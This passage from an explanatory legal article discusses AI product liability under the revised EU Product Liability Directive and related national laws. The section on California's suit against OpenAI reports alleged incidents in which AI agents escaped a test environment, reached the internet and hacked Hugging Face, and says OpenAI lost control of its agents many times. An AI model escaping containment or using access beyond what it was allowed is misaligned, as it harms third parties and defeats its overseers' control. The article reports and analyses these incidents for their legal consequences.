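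Proving a defect inside a neural network could be almost impossible for an ordinary person, so the directive allows courts to presume one. According to Mondaq's *Defective by Design*, a court must presume the defect, the causal link or both if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the injured person shows that a defect or its causal role is likely. DataGuidance says a claimant doesn't have to explain an AI system's specific characteristics to show that proof is excessively difficult. The manufacturer can rebut the presumption.

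Abungu gives the example of an agent that controls a home and turns on the stove while the resident sleeps. Suppose the resident is burned, the stove's log shows that it came on without a command, and other owners have reported the same thing. The resident can't say what happened inside the network but has shown that a defect is likely, so a court could presume one. The manufacturer might rebut the presumption with evidence that a child pressed the button.

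A guarantee can help the manufacturer here. If a proof shows that the software never turns on the stove without a command, the court has a reason to look for another cause, such as a faulty switch, as long as the proof's assumptions held on the night of the fire. A manufacturer with only test results is in a weaker position, because even a failure rate of one in a million doesn't rule out that the software caused this fire.

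Courts can also order a company to disclose evidence once the claimant has made a plausible case, and can presume a defect if the company refuses. An organisation that never recorded its tests may therefore struggle to use them in its defence.

The directive still leaves some losses uncovered, because only individuals can claim, and only for certain kinds of damage, such as injury, damaged property and lost data. If a program wrongly refuses someone a loan, that person cannot claim under the directive for the lost opportunity. Whether a product is defective depends on how safe people are entitled to expect it to be, so occasional failures don't by themselves make it defective. The supplier of the call-ranking program could argue that nobody is entitled to expect it to catch every heart attack. A manufacturer can also avoid liability by showing that the scientific and technical knowledge of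 the time could not have revealed the defect, unless the country has removed this defence for that kind of product. The maker of a program with an undiscovered weakness like KataGo's might rely on this defence.

The new rules apply to products that reach the market from 9 December 2026. Older products stay under the 1985 directive unless a later update substantially modifies them. Each member state must also pass its own law. By June, Mondaq's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* listed ten countries with published drafts, but only Hungary had adopted a law. On 4 December, the law firm Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reported that Ireland had not yet published a draft, though the government expected to meet the deadline. If a country is late, an injured person generally can't rely on the directive itself against a private company.

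A separate AI Liability Directive would have covered fault-based claims, but the European Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025, so national law still governs them (Micallef Grimaud, 2026, *The EU's Approach To AI Liability*). In Britain, the Law Commission proposed in October 2026 to extend strict product liability to software and AI, and its consultation runs until January 2027.

### California's suit against OpenAI

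A case now before a California court also concerns foreseeability. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke out of an isolated test environment, reached the internet and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on November 16. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), his office alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI knew the models were dangerous but chose to test them in a flawed environment without proper oversight.

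California's suit accuses OpenAI of creating a public nuisance and violating the state's unfair competition law, so the court won't necessarily apply the tests used in negligence. The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* notes that no court has tested the allegations. Bonta's office also says OpenAI ignored or missed signs of the escape and has admitted losing control of its agents at least 80 times during testing.

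OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said the company had made an extensive and transparent effort to understand and address the problem. In a statement quoted in Gulf News' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, he added that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a challenge every major AI lab has identified. OpenAI had earlier called the attack a "warning shot" and evidence that capable agents can now take dangerous actions "that no human directed".

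Both sides can accept that no employee ordered the attack or foresaw each step. Bonta describes the harm broadly, as what happens when a company tests dangerous models in a weak enclosure. His case will be stronger if many of the 80 incidents came before July, because later ones can't show what OpenAI knew at the time. The company's point about other labs suggests that OpenAI was no more careless than its competitors, but if the labs knew about the problem before the attack, it also suggests that OpenAI could have foreseen it.

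The duties call for somewhat different preparation depending on the kind of procedure.

| Duty | With an algorithm | With a heuristic |
|---|---|---|
| Find out whether the AI Act applies | Record how people built the system, since a proof of correctness doesn't settle the matter | Record whether people wrote the rules or training produced them |
| Explain a decision to the person affected | Say which data mattered and what would have changed the result, and don't rely on the proof alone | Give the same information by rerunning the actual system, and don't rely on an approximate model |
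| Take reasonable care | Check the specification, the data and the conditions of the proof | Measure the error rate and take the precautions it justifies |
| Answer for a defective product | Keep the proof and evidence that its conditions held | Keep test results and detailed logs of individual decisions |
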